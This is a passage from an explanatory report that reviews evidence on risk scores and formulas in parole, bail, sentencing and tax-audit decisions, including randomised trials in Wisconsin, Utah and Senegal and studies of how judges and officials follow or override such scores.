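The board released slightly more of the refused men at their second hearings than predicted. If it had first refused them because of damning facts missing from the records, it should have released fewer than predicted. This is only indirect evidence about risk, and some men may have changed between hearings. The second group is more informative because it shows what refused men did after leaving prison. The model predicted their overall arrests well but underestimated violent ones. They left prison about nine months after their last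 hearing on average, which gave them little time to become much safer.

Laqueur and Copus calculated that if the whole prediction error for the 2017 group came from the extra men whom the earlier board would have refused, those men's risk of arrest would have been about 50% higher than predicted. To be cautious, they repeated their calculations assuming that every refused man's risk was twice what the model predicted.

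The board released about 20% of applicants in 2015. Even on the cautious assumption, it could have released 49% without raising the arrest rate among those released, and equalised release rates between racial groups with almost no trade-off. If the predictions were right, it could have released 80%. On the cautious assumption, it could instead have released the same number of men and cut their arrest rate from 33% to 17%.

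If the board releases more men and the arrest rate stays the same, police make more arrests. If it releases 200 of 1,000 men and police arrest 33% of them, that is 66 men. If it releases 490 with the same arrest rate, that is about 162. Some of the additional arrests would have happened later anyway, because many men refused parole leave prison when their sentence ends. But the study doesn't show that the board could have doubled releases without more crime in the meantime.

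The potential gain is so large because the board's choices had little to do with risk. Police arrested 31% of the men released between 2012 and 2015 within three years of their release, and the model predicts that the figure would have been 35% if the board had released everyone. Only about 1% of the men paroled after serving time for second-degree murder were arrested again for a violent crime, compared with almost 12% of those who had served time for third-degree burglary. That suggests the board was punishing the original crime or avoiding political blame. New York law allows it to consider more than risk, and Laqueur and Copus accept that they cannot tell whether the board predicted risk badly or had other priorities. Their study is stronger evidence of what the board gave up for those priorities than of poor judgment.

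### RisCanvi and its possible replacements

To build their alternatives to RisCanvi, Singh and Castillo wrote software that used the legal definition of reoffending to label 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They trained their formulas on the earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. Testing on later cases is sensible because an agency has to apply a formula to people released after those it was trained on. The numbers of people in this table are approximate.

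| Formula | Reoffenders flagged | Other people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 90 (16%) | 70 (5%) |
| New points table | 450 (83%) | 570 (43%) |
| Lowest score from 78 points tables | 380 (69%) | 370 (28%) |

The new points table flagged about five times as many reoffenders as RisCanvi, but also about eight times as many people who did not reoffend. Replacing RisCanvi with it would add about 500 false positives and remove about 370 false negatives. The change would be worthwhile if a false negative were at least 1.4 times as bad as a false positive. The published US estimates of this ratio that Chouldechova cites are all higher, but RisCanvi would be the better choice if the two errors were equally bad.

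Part of the difference may come from the cutoff. RisCanvi flagged only about 8% of people, and the same formula with a lower cutoff would have flagged more of those who reoffended.

### When equally good models disagree

Many formulas can fit the same records about equally well. If they give a prisoner different ratings, the one he gets depends on which formula the agency happened to choose. Singh and Castillo collected 78 points tables with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. Two tables picked at random gave the same result for a random person 91% of the time. All 78 gave the same result for nearly 70% of people, and most of the differences were for people close to the cutoff.

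Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee this much agreement. If 27 of the 78 tables were wrong about each person, the average error rate would be 35%, but 27 × 51 = 1,377 of the 3,003 possible pairs of tables would disagree about each person, so two random tables would agree only 54% of the time. The Catalan tables agreed more often because they tended to make mistakes about the same people, even though their weights differed considerably. But they were all points tables that had to meet the same conditions, and a wider range of models might disagree more. Earlier research on COMPAS data often found more disagreement.

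Even in Catalonia, the choice of table could change the result for roughly 560 of the 1,881 people. Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the tables produces. They compare this to the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and argue that it works like an automatic appeal for prisoners who can't see the formula or find a better one.

Compared with the single points table, the lowest-risk rule made about 200 fewer false positives and 80 more false negatives. It is the better choice unless a false negative is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false positive. Its good results may come partly from the training data, though. For releases from 2015 to 2018, Singh and Castillo could include only people who had already reoffended, because nobody else had been out for five years when the 2019 test group left prison. As a result, about 55% of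 the training cases were reoffenders, compared with 29% of the test cases, and the tables probably overestimated risk. Taking the lowest score partly corrects for that, but a higher cutoff on a single table might do the same. The rule also gives the agency a new way to influence results, because adding tables can lower people's scores but never raise them.

### COMPAS against lay people

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid cast doubt on COMPAS by finding that people recruited online could predict reoffending almost as accurately. Their 400 participants read short descriptions of real defendants and were right 62% of the time about who would reoffend within two years, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

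Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result. But the experiment's design had helped the participants, who saw only five relevant facts about each defendant and learned after every answer whether they were right. A parole board has to sort through much more information and may wait years to learn what happened, if it ever does.

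Lin and colleagues then tried other data and conditions. When participants predicted violent crime without feedback, their accuracy was 60%, against 89% for COMPAS. But only 11% of the defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, so predicting "no" every time would have been as accurate as COMPAS.

Rankings give a fairer comparison. Participants saw 15 facts about each person in data from one southwestern state. The half they ranked as riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely better than chance. The half that a standard risk tool ranked as riskiest included 74%. With only five facts, participants generally ranked people about as well as the tools did. Lin and colleagues' results weaken the case against risk tools, but they don't show how well an experienced parole board would have done.

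### How accurate PATTERN is

The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested PATTERN, the federal prison tool, on 40,293 people released between October 2018 and September 2019. The reviewers calculated the scores afterwards from old records. For the last assessment before release, the AUC was between 0.745 and 0.776, depending on sex, type of offence and length of follow-up.

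Among men, 10% of those in the minimum-risk category had a new arrest or returned to federal custody within three years, compared with 31% at low risk, 59% at medium risk and 78% at high risk. If medium and high count as flagged, the tool wrongly flagged 29% of the men who were not rearrested or returned to custody and missed 30% of those who were. For women, the figures were 11% and 64%. The tool's predictions of violence were much less precise, and about two-thirds of the men it flagged for violence had no violent arrest within three years.

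Scores from the last assessment predicted reoffending better than those from the first, which supports updating a score during a sentence. Of the men whose risk category fell in prison, 36% reoffended, compared with 47% of those whose category stayed the same. That doesn't prove that prison courses changed them, since the men who finished courses may already have been more determined to stay out of trouble. The review didn't compare PATTERN with an official's judgment, so these figures don't show that using PATTERN would lead to better choices.

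### What a tax model should predict

Random audits of tax returns avoid the selective labels problem more cleanly, because researchers can test any ranking on them. Where a country has no random audits, researchers have to correct for how officials chose which returns to audit. *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning* (Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, 2022) did this for Italian sole traders and estimated that replacing the least productive audits with ones picked by a model would uncover considerably more evasion.

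The result also depends on what the model predicts, as these two invented taxpayers show.

| | Low earner | High earner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the return understates tax | 60% | 30% |
| Average amount missing if it does | $500 | $20,000 |
| Expected revenue from an audit | $300 | $6,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $100 | $5,000 |
| Expected revenue per dollar spent | $3.00 | $1.20 |

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) found in IRS data that a model predicting whether a return is wrong puts low earners first for audit, and that predicting how much tax is missing instead moves audits towards people with high incomes and raises more revenue. The paper warned that focusing narrowly on revenue per dollar spent could move audits back towards people with lower incomes, whose returns are cheaper to check.

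Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023) found in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* that a dollar spent auditing high earners brings in more revenue than a dollar spent auditing people with below-median incomes, even though each audit of a high earner costs more. They also count the extra tax that people pay in the years after an audit, which a model trained only on what examiners find would not account for.

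### Officials who ignore scores and people who adapt

These comparisons assume that officials would follow the score. Rambachan and Ludwig call full compliance a thought exercise, and the record of New York's parole board suggests that officials may not comply. A 2011 law told the board to focus on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending, and the board adopted COMPAS. But Laqueur and Copus report that the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and advocacy group, read 168 transcripts of hearings that ended in refusal and found that most of the prisoners had low-risk scores. If the board was refusing them because of their original crimes, a more accurate score would not have helped them.

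Old cases also reflect how people behaved under the old system. If Italy's tax authority started using a model, traders might become more honest or hide their income in other ways, so audits could find more or less additional evasion than estimated. Finding out would require a trial with real audits, like those in Senegal.

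## Randomised trials in courts and tax offices

A randomised trial shows how officials use a score, which researchers have to assume when they run simulations on old cases. A computer randomly assigns each case to one of two groups, and officials see the score only for cases in the first group. With enough cases, the two groups contain similar people, even in ways that nobody recorded. If the groups later differ in arrests or days in jail by more than chance would produce, the likely cause is that officials saw the score in one group.

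Before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence than randomised trials. If a county jails fewer people after adopting a risk score, the cause may be a new prosecutor or a fall in crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on bail, sentencing and parole, cites an analysis that pooled 22 non-randomised studies. The analysis found small reductions in incarceration where officials used risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

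Trials are rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one on bail in Wisconsin as the first field trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions, and the research on Pennsylvania's parole forecasts did not use random assignment. An experiment in Philadelphia came earlier, if bail guidelines count. In 1981 and 1982, Goldkamp and Gottfredson randomly chose eight judges to use guidelines and eight to work without them. They report in *Judicial Decision Guidelines for Bail* (1984) that the guidelines made bail more consistent and equitable. With so few judges, one or two unusually strict ones could have affected the comparison.

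The more recent court trials also tested bail decisions, and two large tax trials took place in Senegal. None of these trials tested a parole or benefit score, so their results apply to parole and benefit decisions only by analogy.

### The Public Safety Assessment

The Wisconsin trial and a later one in Utah both tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions give to judges. The foundation Arnold Ventures paid for the PSA's development. The PSA uses a newly arrested person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, but not their race or sex.

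The formula turns these facts into three scores. Two measure the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each on a scale from 1 to 6. The third is a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation, such as release without payment or cash bail. These rules reflect local law, resources and tolerance for risk, so two people with identical scores can get different recommendations in different places.

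The printout lists the nine answers and the events in the person's record that produced them. A lawyer who receives it can spot a conviction that belongs to someone else and work out what difference it made, which Glenn Rodríguez could not do with his COMPAS score.

### Wisconsin: small changes in decisions, none in outcomes

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials in Dane County, Wisconsin, received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a random half of first hearings after arrest. They could release people on a signature or require cash bail, and those who could pay the bail also went home.

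In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. They counted cash bail as a mistake if the person would have behaved well after release on a signature, and a signature release as a mistake if the person then missed court or committed a new crime. Nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved without it, which is an example of the selective labels problem.

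Random assignment avoids this problem when the aim is only to compare the two groups. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each. Without the score, judges release 700 on a signature, and 560 of those behave well. With the score, they release 720, and 590 behave well. Because people are assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number who would behave well if released. With the score, 30 more of these people get a signature release, so 30 fewer get unnecessary bail. Mistaken releases also fall from 140 to 130, so the score prevents 40 errors in total. The researchers can work this out without knowing how many people in either group got bail unnecessarily.

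In the real data, the score made no significant difference to errors of either kind. The judge's decisions matched its recommendation in 70% of cases without the score and 76% with it, but the extra agreement did not make decisions more accurate overall or for any racial group or sex.

The method assumes that the score affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This assumption could fail if a judge told a defendant at the hearing that the score was high. The same judges handled cases with and without the score, so they might have learned from the printouts which facts to look for and used that knowledge in cases without it. That would make the score look less useful than it was.

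It is harder to judge what would have happened if the score alone had determined each decision, because no court used it that way. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the outcome is missing whenever the score recommended release but the judge required bail, so researchers can only calculate a range. In Dane County, fewer than one case in ten was of this kind, so the range was narrow enough to be informative.

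Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score alone would have required unnecessary bail considerably more often than the judges did, especially from non-white defendants. Differences in the share of mistaken releases were generally too small to distinguish from chance. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It was also harsher than the judges, though that result is weak evidence about the much stronger models released since.

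The result could change with the weight given to each kind of error. For violent crime, the judges did better than the score alone unless a mistaken release was counted as more than about 2.9 times as bad as unnecessary bail. Above that ratio, the data did not show which was better. The researchers tried ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, and the score alone was never clearly better.

The trial's final results, published by Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, were similar. The score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 58% were released on a signature when officials lacked the score and 45% when they had it. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But 28% of people whose officials had the score committed a new offence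 before their case ended, against 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Danser and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. The PSA may not have distinguished risk well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Or bail may have had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to pay bail. These are the "preventable" cases that a triage score is meant to identify.

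If that estimate is right, officials using bail could prevent misconduct by only about 50 of every 1,000 people arrested, even with a perfect score. A score could also have done some good by leading officials to require bail less often, but the PSA recommended bail in 36% of cases, while officials without it required bail in only 25%.

The county began using the score more widely before it had the final results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that officials would receive the score for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020, and the final report came four years later.

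### Utah: the same score, much stricter judges

The Utah trial covered 9,855 first arrests in four counties. Judges made their first release decision from files, without a hearing, so neither the defendant nor a lawyer could speak. They saw the charges, a sworn statement of a paragraph or two, usually from the arresting officer, and any criminal history they chose to look up online. In a random half of cases they also saw the PSA. Defendants could not know whether the judge had seen it, so the assumption about their behaviour is safer than in Wisconsin. The trial excluded people whose out-of-state records Utah's software could not read.

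The two trials look very different side by side. The percentages below come from the published counts and shares of cases.

| | Wisconsin | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| PSA recommended against release without payment | 36% | 35% |
| Judges required cash bail, without the score | 25% | 82% |
| Judges required cash bail, with the score | 26% | 76% |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation, without the score | 70% | 42% |
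| Decisions that matched the recommendation, with the score | 76% | 48% |

The PSA recommended release about equally often in both places, but Utah's judges required bail more than three times as often as Dane County's. In each trial, judges agreed with the score about six percentage points more often when they saw it. Utah's judges then required bail less often, because they had been much stricter than the score. In Dane County, the shifts towards leniency and strictness almost cancelled out. Whether a score makes a court more lenient therefore depends heavily on how its judges were deciding cases before.

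Utah's judges often required cash bail when the PSA recommended release, even if they had seen the score. They did so in 46.1% of all cases in the group with the score and 52.7% in the group without it. Counting only the cases in which the PSA recommended release, judges required bail in about 72% when they had seen the recommendation and about 80% when they had not.

Imai and colleagues report the rate of new offences over two years for each combination of decision and recommendation. Combined, these rates come to about 17% for people whose judge had the score and 16% for the others. Chance could easily explain that gap, although a real increase of one or two percentage points is also possible. For every 100 people arrested, the score led judges to release about five more without payment, with no clear increase in new offences.

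Whether that is an improvement depends on how much bail harms people who must find the money or stay in jail. The more weight Imai and colleagues gave that harm, the more often decisions made with the score were the better ones.

### What carries over to parole

A bail decision is about someone not yet convicted of the new charge, and it lasts only until the case ends. Judges are mainly supposed to consider whether the person will return to court and avoid committing new crimes. A parole decision can add years to someone's time in prison and can depend on more than risk. The accuracy results from Wisconsin therefore can't be applied to parole scores, which use different facts to predict behaviour over a much longer period.

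The finding that bail rarely prevents misconduct does not apply to parole, because many people pay bail and go home, whereas a prisoner stays in prison if the parole board refuses release.

The need to test the whole process does carry over to parole. The PSA modestly influenced judges who were free to ignore it, and more agreement with the score did not produce better outcomes in Wisconsin. A parole board could run a similar trial by giving members a score in a random half of hearings. The results would take longer, but the board would not have to release anyone at random, because its members would still make every decision.

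A trial of that kind would not settle whether a bar like Louisiana's is justified. The more relevant finding is that the PSA alone would have restricted more people unnecessarily than the judges did. TIGER is a different formula and might do better or worse, but the Wisconsin result is a reason to compare a score's decisions with those of the officials it would overrule before making it binding.

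### Senegal: inspectors against a risk formula

Tax inspectors in Senegal usually choose which firms to audit. *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018) sets out a trial in which inspectors would choose half of the year's audits and researchers would use a risk formula to choose the other half. Inspectors nominated their firms first, without knowing which ones the formula would select. The researchers then ranked firms by risk score and selected the same number, starting with the highest scores.

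The formula checked for mismatches with outside records, such as undeclared sales, and for figures, such as a low profit rate, that were unusual among firms of similar size in the same sector.

The plan covered 317 full audits by teams and 798 short ones by individual inspectors. The trial compared the firms that each method chose, so firms were not randomly assigned to a method. But for short audits, the researchers randomly assigned the firms chosen by the formula to inspectors and randomised the order of the work, so that inspectors could not leave those cases until last. They also added 202 randomly chosen firms. Only 16 of the 317 full audits were of firms that both methods had picked.

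In the latest version of the results, *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026) report that audits chosen by the formula were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those chosen by inspectors, and detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

The size of the gap is uncertain, because an earlier version, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), put it at 89%. *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2021) had found equal rates of evasion, with inspectors raising more in fines because they chose larger firms. The trial was the same, so the changes must come from later audit results, corrections to the data or different methods of analysis. A World Bank check of the newest version, also titled *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*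 (Reyes Retana and Smith, 2026), reproduced every table and chart in the main paper. That makes a calculation error less likely, but it doesn't test whether the researchers chose the best method. In all the versions, the formula brought in less money.

Some of the gap may come from audits that never happened. If inspectors carried out 80 of every 100 audits they had chosen and 63 of every 100 the formula had chosen, and every audit found the same amount, the formula's list would bring in 21% less. In an earlier summary, Brockmeyer reported that the firms' recorded characteristics could not explain why inspectors carried out fewer of the formula's audits. Inspectors may have preferred their own cases, or known that some of the firms the formula chose had closed or would be impossible to audit.

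The formula ranked firms by signs of misreporting and compared each with firms of its own size, so its design did not particularly favour large firms, where the same rate of evasion is worth more money. The trial therefore does not show how well a formula designed to predict revenue would have performed. But Brockmeyer and colleagues estimated that a machine-learning model would have found only moderately more evasion, which suggests that a better formula would have closed only part of the gap.

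### Property tax in Dakar

A second trial in Senegal had nearly the opposite result. Property owners there owe an annual tax based on the rent their property earns or could earn. In Dakar, the capital, few sales or rental contracts reach the tax authority, so officials had estimated values by visiting properties and using their judgment.

In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) tested an alternative during the country's first digital property tax census. They randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, into two equal groups. In one group, officials set the property values. In the other, a formula calculated them from satellite images and from features that officials recorded on site. In those neighbourhoods, the researchers also applied a second formula that used only a property's location and built area, both collected remotely.

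Certified property assessors valued 2,289 of the properties to provide a benchmark for each method. Compared with officials' judgment, the formula that used officials' inputs cut the average error by 45%, and the simpler formula without them cut it by 56%. The simpler formula had fitted the original data less well, but it was more accurate in practice because officials often recorded a property's features wrongly.

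Officials undervalued expensive properties most. This had a large effect on tax bills because the basic rate is 8.6%, but owners who live in their property pay only 3.6% on the first 1.5 million francs of annual value. A home with a true value of 6 million francs should have a bill of 441,000 francs, or 7.4%. If an official values it at 3 million, the bill is 183,000 francs, or 3.1% of the true value. For the most expensive fifth of properties, the three methods produced these tax rates:

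| How the value was set | Tax as a share of true annual value |
|---|---|
| Officials' judgment | 1.7% |
| Formula with officials' inputs | 5.2% |
| Formula without officials' inputs | 6.6% |
| Correct value under the tax code | 8.6% |

When officials used their own judgment, the cheapest fifth of properties faced a tax rate of 3.8%, more than twice the rate for the most expensive fifth. The tax code implied a rate of 4.4% for the cheapest fifth.

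Corruption doesn't seem to be the main reason officials undervalued expensive properties. When Knebelmann and colleagues asked them to estimate property values from photographs, they undervalued the expensive ones just as they did at work, although they had nothing to gain. They also valued the same property 31% lower when the researchers described its owner as retired.

Officials, however, were less likely than the formula to overvalue the cheapest properties. They seemed to make good use of local information, and did better when they met the owner or when the property had a tenant. Knebelmann and colleagues therefore suggest using officials for the cheapest fifth if the government particularly wants to avoid overcharging those owners, and the simpler formula for the rest. The authority would need to identify the cheapest fifth before valuing it, perhaps with a first estimate from the formula.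 Mistakes at that stage would leave some poorer owners with the formula's valuation, which is more likely to overcharge them.

The assessors' valuations are an imperfect standard. Only one assessor valued each property, so nobody can tell how much two would have disagreed. The researchers had also used assessors' values to build the formulas, which could have given the formulas an unfair advantage. To check for this, they tested the formulas on properties they had not used to build them. They also built new formulas from values collected in surveys. These formulas were less accurate but still beat officials' judgment.

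Taxpayers did not object to the formula. Knebelmann and colleagues showed them hypothetical tax bills, varying both the amount and the valuation method at random. The method made no significant difference to whether they said they would pay. After learning that the formula made the tax fairer, they showed a modest preference for it. But the survey varied the method separately from the amount, whereas in practice the formula raised total assessments by 68%. Owners of expensive homes may be less accepting of a real bill for three or four times what they would have paid before.

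### Why the two Senegal results differ

The officials in the two trials differed in expertise. The audit inspectors were highly skilled and may have known things about firms that no tax record showed. The officials in the property census had no reliable source of prices, and their estimates varied widely. The identity of the official explained 34% of the variation in errors, so an owner's bill depended a good deal on which official visited.

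The data available for building the formulas differed even more. In Dakar the researchers could fit theirs to 4,916 valuations by professional assessors. The audit team had no record of how much tax each firm was evading, so it built its score from warning signs that tax authorities elsewhere use. The difference in data can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers expected machine learning to add little.

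The audit task was also harder. Location and size reveal a lot about what a building would rent for, and an owner can't easily hide either from a satellite, whereas a firm that evades tax tries to make its records look normal. After the formula chose a firm, an inspector still had to carry out the audit and find the missing income. In Dakar, the formula produced the valuation itself.

These explanations are plausible, but neither trial varied expertise, data and difficulty separately, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The US tax authority falls between the two cases because its random audits give it better data on evasion than Senegal had, but its taxpayers can hide income as Senegal's firms can. Only a trial with its own examiners would show whether they or its formulas choose audits better.

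## How officials use scores and what the public thinks of them

Most agencies introduce a score without randomly assigning cases, so researchers have to look for a fair comparison in how they rolled it out. Parole researchers found one in Pennsylvania because some of the data arrived late.

### Pennsylvania's parole board

After two men on parole killed two police officers in 2008, Pennsylvania's governor ordered a review of the parole system, and the National Institute of Justice later paid for a forecasting tool. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) evaluates the tool, which Berk, a criminologist, had helped to build. The tool combines the votes of many decision trees to predict whether someone will be arrested for a violent crime, arrested for another crime, or not arrested. It also rates each forecast's reliability as low, medium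 or high.

The board began receiving forecasts between July and December 2012. Some prisoners' data were not ready before their hearings, so the board decided those cases without a forecast. The delays seemed to have little to do with the prisoners, and the groups with and without forecasts were similar in age, earlier arrests and conduct in prison. But staff had prioritized people serving time for violent crimes, who made up 54% of the group with forecasts and 34% of the group without.

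At first hearings, the board paroled 62% of prisoners when it had no forecast and 58% when it had one. The group with forecasts had 20 percentage points more violent offenders, which could explain about half of that gap. The board paroled 52% of violent offenders and 62% of others, so the difference in offenders alone would lower the release rate by about two points.

The forecasts made more difference to non-violent offenders than to violent ones. Among non-violent offenders with a highly reliable prediction of a violent arrest, the board paroled 54% when it had not received the prediction and 39% when it had. Among violent offenders with such a prediction, the figures were 40% and 41%. Berk concluded that the general pattern of releases had barely changed, partly because the board's older risk tools already used much of the same information.

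He also modelled how the board decided when it had forecasts, and applied the model to hearings without them. The model would have refused parole to 17% of the people the board released and granted it to 48% of those the board refused. These figures imply a release rate of about 70%, but the board released only 58% when it had the forecasts. Models of this kind also mispredicted about 30% of the board's decisions, so many of the apparent reversals may be errors in the model.

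Once most hearings had forecasts, the odds of a violent arrest on parole, compared with no arrest, fell by 34%, and the odds of any other arrest fell by 19%. This means the share of parolees arrested within two years fell from roughly 35% to 30%. But this is a before-and-after comparison, so a change in how parole officers supervised people could have produced the same figures. Berk knew of no such change, but accepted that the fall looked large for such small changes in the board's decisions. Staff had also spent months explaining to board members how to use the forecasts, and this training may have led the members to read the rest of the file more carefully. The study cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the training.

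### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky and Virginia adopted scores explicitly to reduce their jail and prison populations, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. Kentucky had used some kind of pretrial score since the 1970s. A 2011 law required judges to consider it and made release without cash bail the default for people at low or moderate risk.

Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar, examined more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) to study a law that required judges to consider risk scores when setting bail. Judges changed the bail they set considerably, but the share of people released before trial rose only slightly, and even that increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes also increased. The law had no effect on the racial gap in detention once Stevenson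 accounted for different regional trends.

A before-and-after comparison of this kind can't show which part of the law influenced judges. The economist Alex Albright compared cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. So the judges were responding to more than information about risk.

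Virginia's score was part of a 1994 reform that abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the state aimed to keep 25% of non-violent offenders out of jail or prison. In 2002 it introduced a points score across the state, with a cutoff meant to identify the quarter of eligible defendants at lowest risk. If a defendant scores below the cutoff, a ticked box on the judge's form recommends "alternative punishment", such as probation.

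In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) first compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it, whose scores were almost the same but whose recommendations differed. Those just below were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation affected sentencing, but judges followed it in fewer than half of cases.

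This comparison covers only people near the cutoff. To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared changes among defendants who were eligible for a score with changes among those who were not. Overall incarceration of non-violent offenders stayed the same. Judges incarcerated fewer people with low scores and more with high scores. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the score less over time.

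One reason was that youth adds a lot to the score, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency. The new score made young defendants four percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older ones. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. A researcher who looked only at reoffending would count this leniency as bad prediction, but the judges may have known the risk and thought a 19-year-old deserved another chance. Studies that simulate a score's use on old cases may therefore overstate how much it would improve decisions. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac found that full compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for the young.

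They also tested two other explanations. One was that prison might have made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, but they found that it reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The other was that the score might have been a poor one. They built their own, and even under ideal conditions it explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although it could still sort many defendants by risk. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, consider a more practical possibility, that judges' use of the score depends on whether treatment is available, since a judge can't send someone to a programme that has no places.

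The racial gap in sentences did not measurably change in Virginia as a whole, though the data could not rule out a moderate increase. The gap widened in the courts where the score had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to make exceptions for white defendants with high scores than for Black defendants with the same scores.

These studies attribute the choices to judges, which is a simplification. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, often with a sentence already agreed, and prosecutors can see the score while they negotiate. The records don't show who decided to depart from the score.

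### Scores as political cover

Virginia also has a score for sex offenders, which can only lengthen the recommended sentence. A high score raises the top of the range by 50%, 100% or 300%. Yet the average sentence for rape fell after the state introduced the score. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores may have made judges more willing to give shorter sentences, because a judge could put some of the blame on the score if the offender later committed a terrible crime. Judges can face a public outcry over such a crime, while nobody hears about the people they held unnecessarily. Albright offers a similar explanation for Kentucky.

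Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing a competitive election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal shortly afterwards. Defendants' misconduct before trial hardly changed.

None of this research can show judges' motives, and judges might instead be taking more care before an election. But if they use scores to deflect blame, accountability weakens, because a judge can point to the formula and the agency that chose it can reply that the judge was free to ignore it.

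### Who improves on the score

How often officials override a score doesn't show whether they are right to do so. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied this question in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which covers a large mid-Atlantic city where about 60 judges set bail between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain.

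A judge who releases more people than the score recommends will usually see more misconduct, which may reflect leniency rather than poor judgment. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the score at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of them miss court or commit a new crime. If only 11 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have done so, the judge's choice of whom to release led to two extra cases. The researchers estimated how jailed defendants would have behaved by using the near-random assignment of cases to lenient and strict judges.

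Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the score and 10% did better. Nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance, and on average overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. In the Wisconsin bail trial, following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judges required. The two findings are compatible because the Wisconsin result partly reflects how strict the recommendations were, whereas Angelova and colleagues tested only how well judges chose whom to release at a given level of strictness.

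The best judges overrode the score about as often as the others, and for similar defendants, but they seem to have made better use of facts that the score left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to jail low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

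The best judges would be hard to identify in advance. They were similar to the others in demographics, politics and experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. An agency that wanted to reserve overrides for people who use them well would have to track the results for years. The findings may not apply to parole boards, because these judges usually decided from a report before a hearing of less than five minutes, while a parole board may learn more from an interview.

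A study of parole officers in Georgia provides some evidence in favour of overriding scores. Each person on parole there gets a score from 1 to 10, which is used to set a recommended level of supervision. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied 8,352 people whose scores were near a cutoff between levels and found that officers overrode the recommendation in 26% of cases. Using the random assignment of officers to parolees, they concluded that stricter overrides reduced arrests over the next three years and that more lenient ones had no significant effect. Powell worked for the agency that supervises these parolees.

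Closer supervision might have reduced arrests just as much among people chosen at random, so the result does not show that officers chose the right people to supervise more strictly. To test the officers' judgment, a researcher would have to compare the people they chose with a random group given the same extra supervision.

More direct evidence that officials can spot a wrong score comes from an American child abuse hotline, where staff decide which calls to investigate. Because of a technical fault, they sometimes saw an incorrect risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that staff, who also had other information such as what the caller said, were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The study can't show that they made the right decision in each case, but a fully automated system would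 have acted on the faulty scores.

### Experiments with hypothetical cases

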